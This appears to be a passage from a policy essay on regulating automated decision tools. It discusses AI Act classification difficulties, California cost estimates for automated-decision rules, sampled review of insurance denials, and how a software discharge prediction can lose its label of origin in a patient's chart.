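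In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 67 employees of a large industrial company classify AI systems under the Act, using a web tool with definitions and examples. Twenty-one reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the one about whether other EU product laws applied and required an outside assessment. In an earlier round with 11 employees, several considered possible misuse when asked about intended use, which often led them to the wrong answer. Schnitzer and colleagues studied one company and did not report how many final classifications were correct, but the results give little reason to think that classifying systems by purpose is easy.

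Before launch, a company has no data on a tool's effects, but it can state the tool's purpose. So it makes sense to classify the tool by purpose before sale and by effect once people use it.

The best cost figures are forecasts from California. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated that the broader rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $835 million in the first year, within a range of $358 million to $1.4 billion. After the agency narrowed the rules in May 2025, it expected that cost to fall by 83%, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). That would leave about $140 million.

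The agency also dropped separate triggers for profiling workers and students, behavioural advertising, and training AI, so the fall does not measure the cost of covering human-reviewed advice alone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the ten-year estimate for the whole package, which also includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. It fell partly because the agency corrected an assumption about audits. The final package would initially cost a typical business between $6,058 and $65,312, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*.

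The California agency could not reliably quantify benefits to consumers such as less discrimination. The only benefit it put a number on was reduced cybercrime. Its estimates therefore show that the narrower rules are much cheaper, but not whether the savings justify the benefits people would lose.

Reviewing a sample of decisions could reduce the workload. Spending two minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 reported denials would have taken 10,000 hours, while careful 20-minute reviews of a random 1% would have taken 1,000. Sampling wouldn't directly protect patients outside the sample, but the insurer would learn how often its rule was wrong. Reliable measurements of review time are also scarce.

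Providers of harmless tools would still bear some of the cost. Suppose 950 of 1,000 exemption claims are correct and each written rebuttal costs €5,000. Providers with correct claims would spend €4.75 million in total, or €95,000 for each of the 50 wrong claims if the rebuttals exposed them all. That could be worth spending for tools that decide who gets medical care but not for tools that sort job advertisements, so a presumption should cover only areas where a wrong decision does serious harm.

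### The 14-day prediction under each label

| Label | Measures that would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output, on the planner's screen | The vendor has to act on uses it knows about, and a new review follows if the number starts to affect payment | The vendor never learns what the insurer does |
| Record, in the patient's chart | The number keeps its source, range and purpose | A nurse repeats the number in their own words |
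| Advice, to the insurer's reviewer | The insurer hides the number in a random sample of cases | Targets based on the model affect the hidden cases too |
| Decision, on day 15 | The notice explains the number's role, and payment continues until someone reviews the case | The patient doesn't appeal |

The hardest gap to close is the nurse's rewording of the prediction. If the nurse sees "14 days, predicted by software" and writes "should be ready to leave in about two weeks", the label of origin is lost without anyone breaking a rule. The insurer's reviewer then reads what looks like a clinical opinion. The insurer could truthfully say that it never used the model, and a blind sample at the insurer would have no label to hide.

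The hospital could detect the influence by hiding the prediction from its own staff for a random tenth of patients. If the insurer paid for an average of 19 days for those patients and 15 for the rest, the prediction would be shortening paid care by four days, regardless of how it was worded when it reached the insurer. But the hospital would need the insurer's payment data, and the insurer has little reason to share it. The averages also wouldn't show whether patients needed those four days. To find out, someone would have to follow both groups after they went home and count the falls, infections and returns to hospital.
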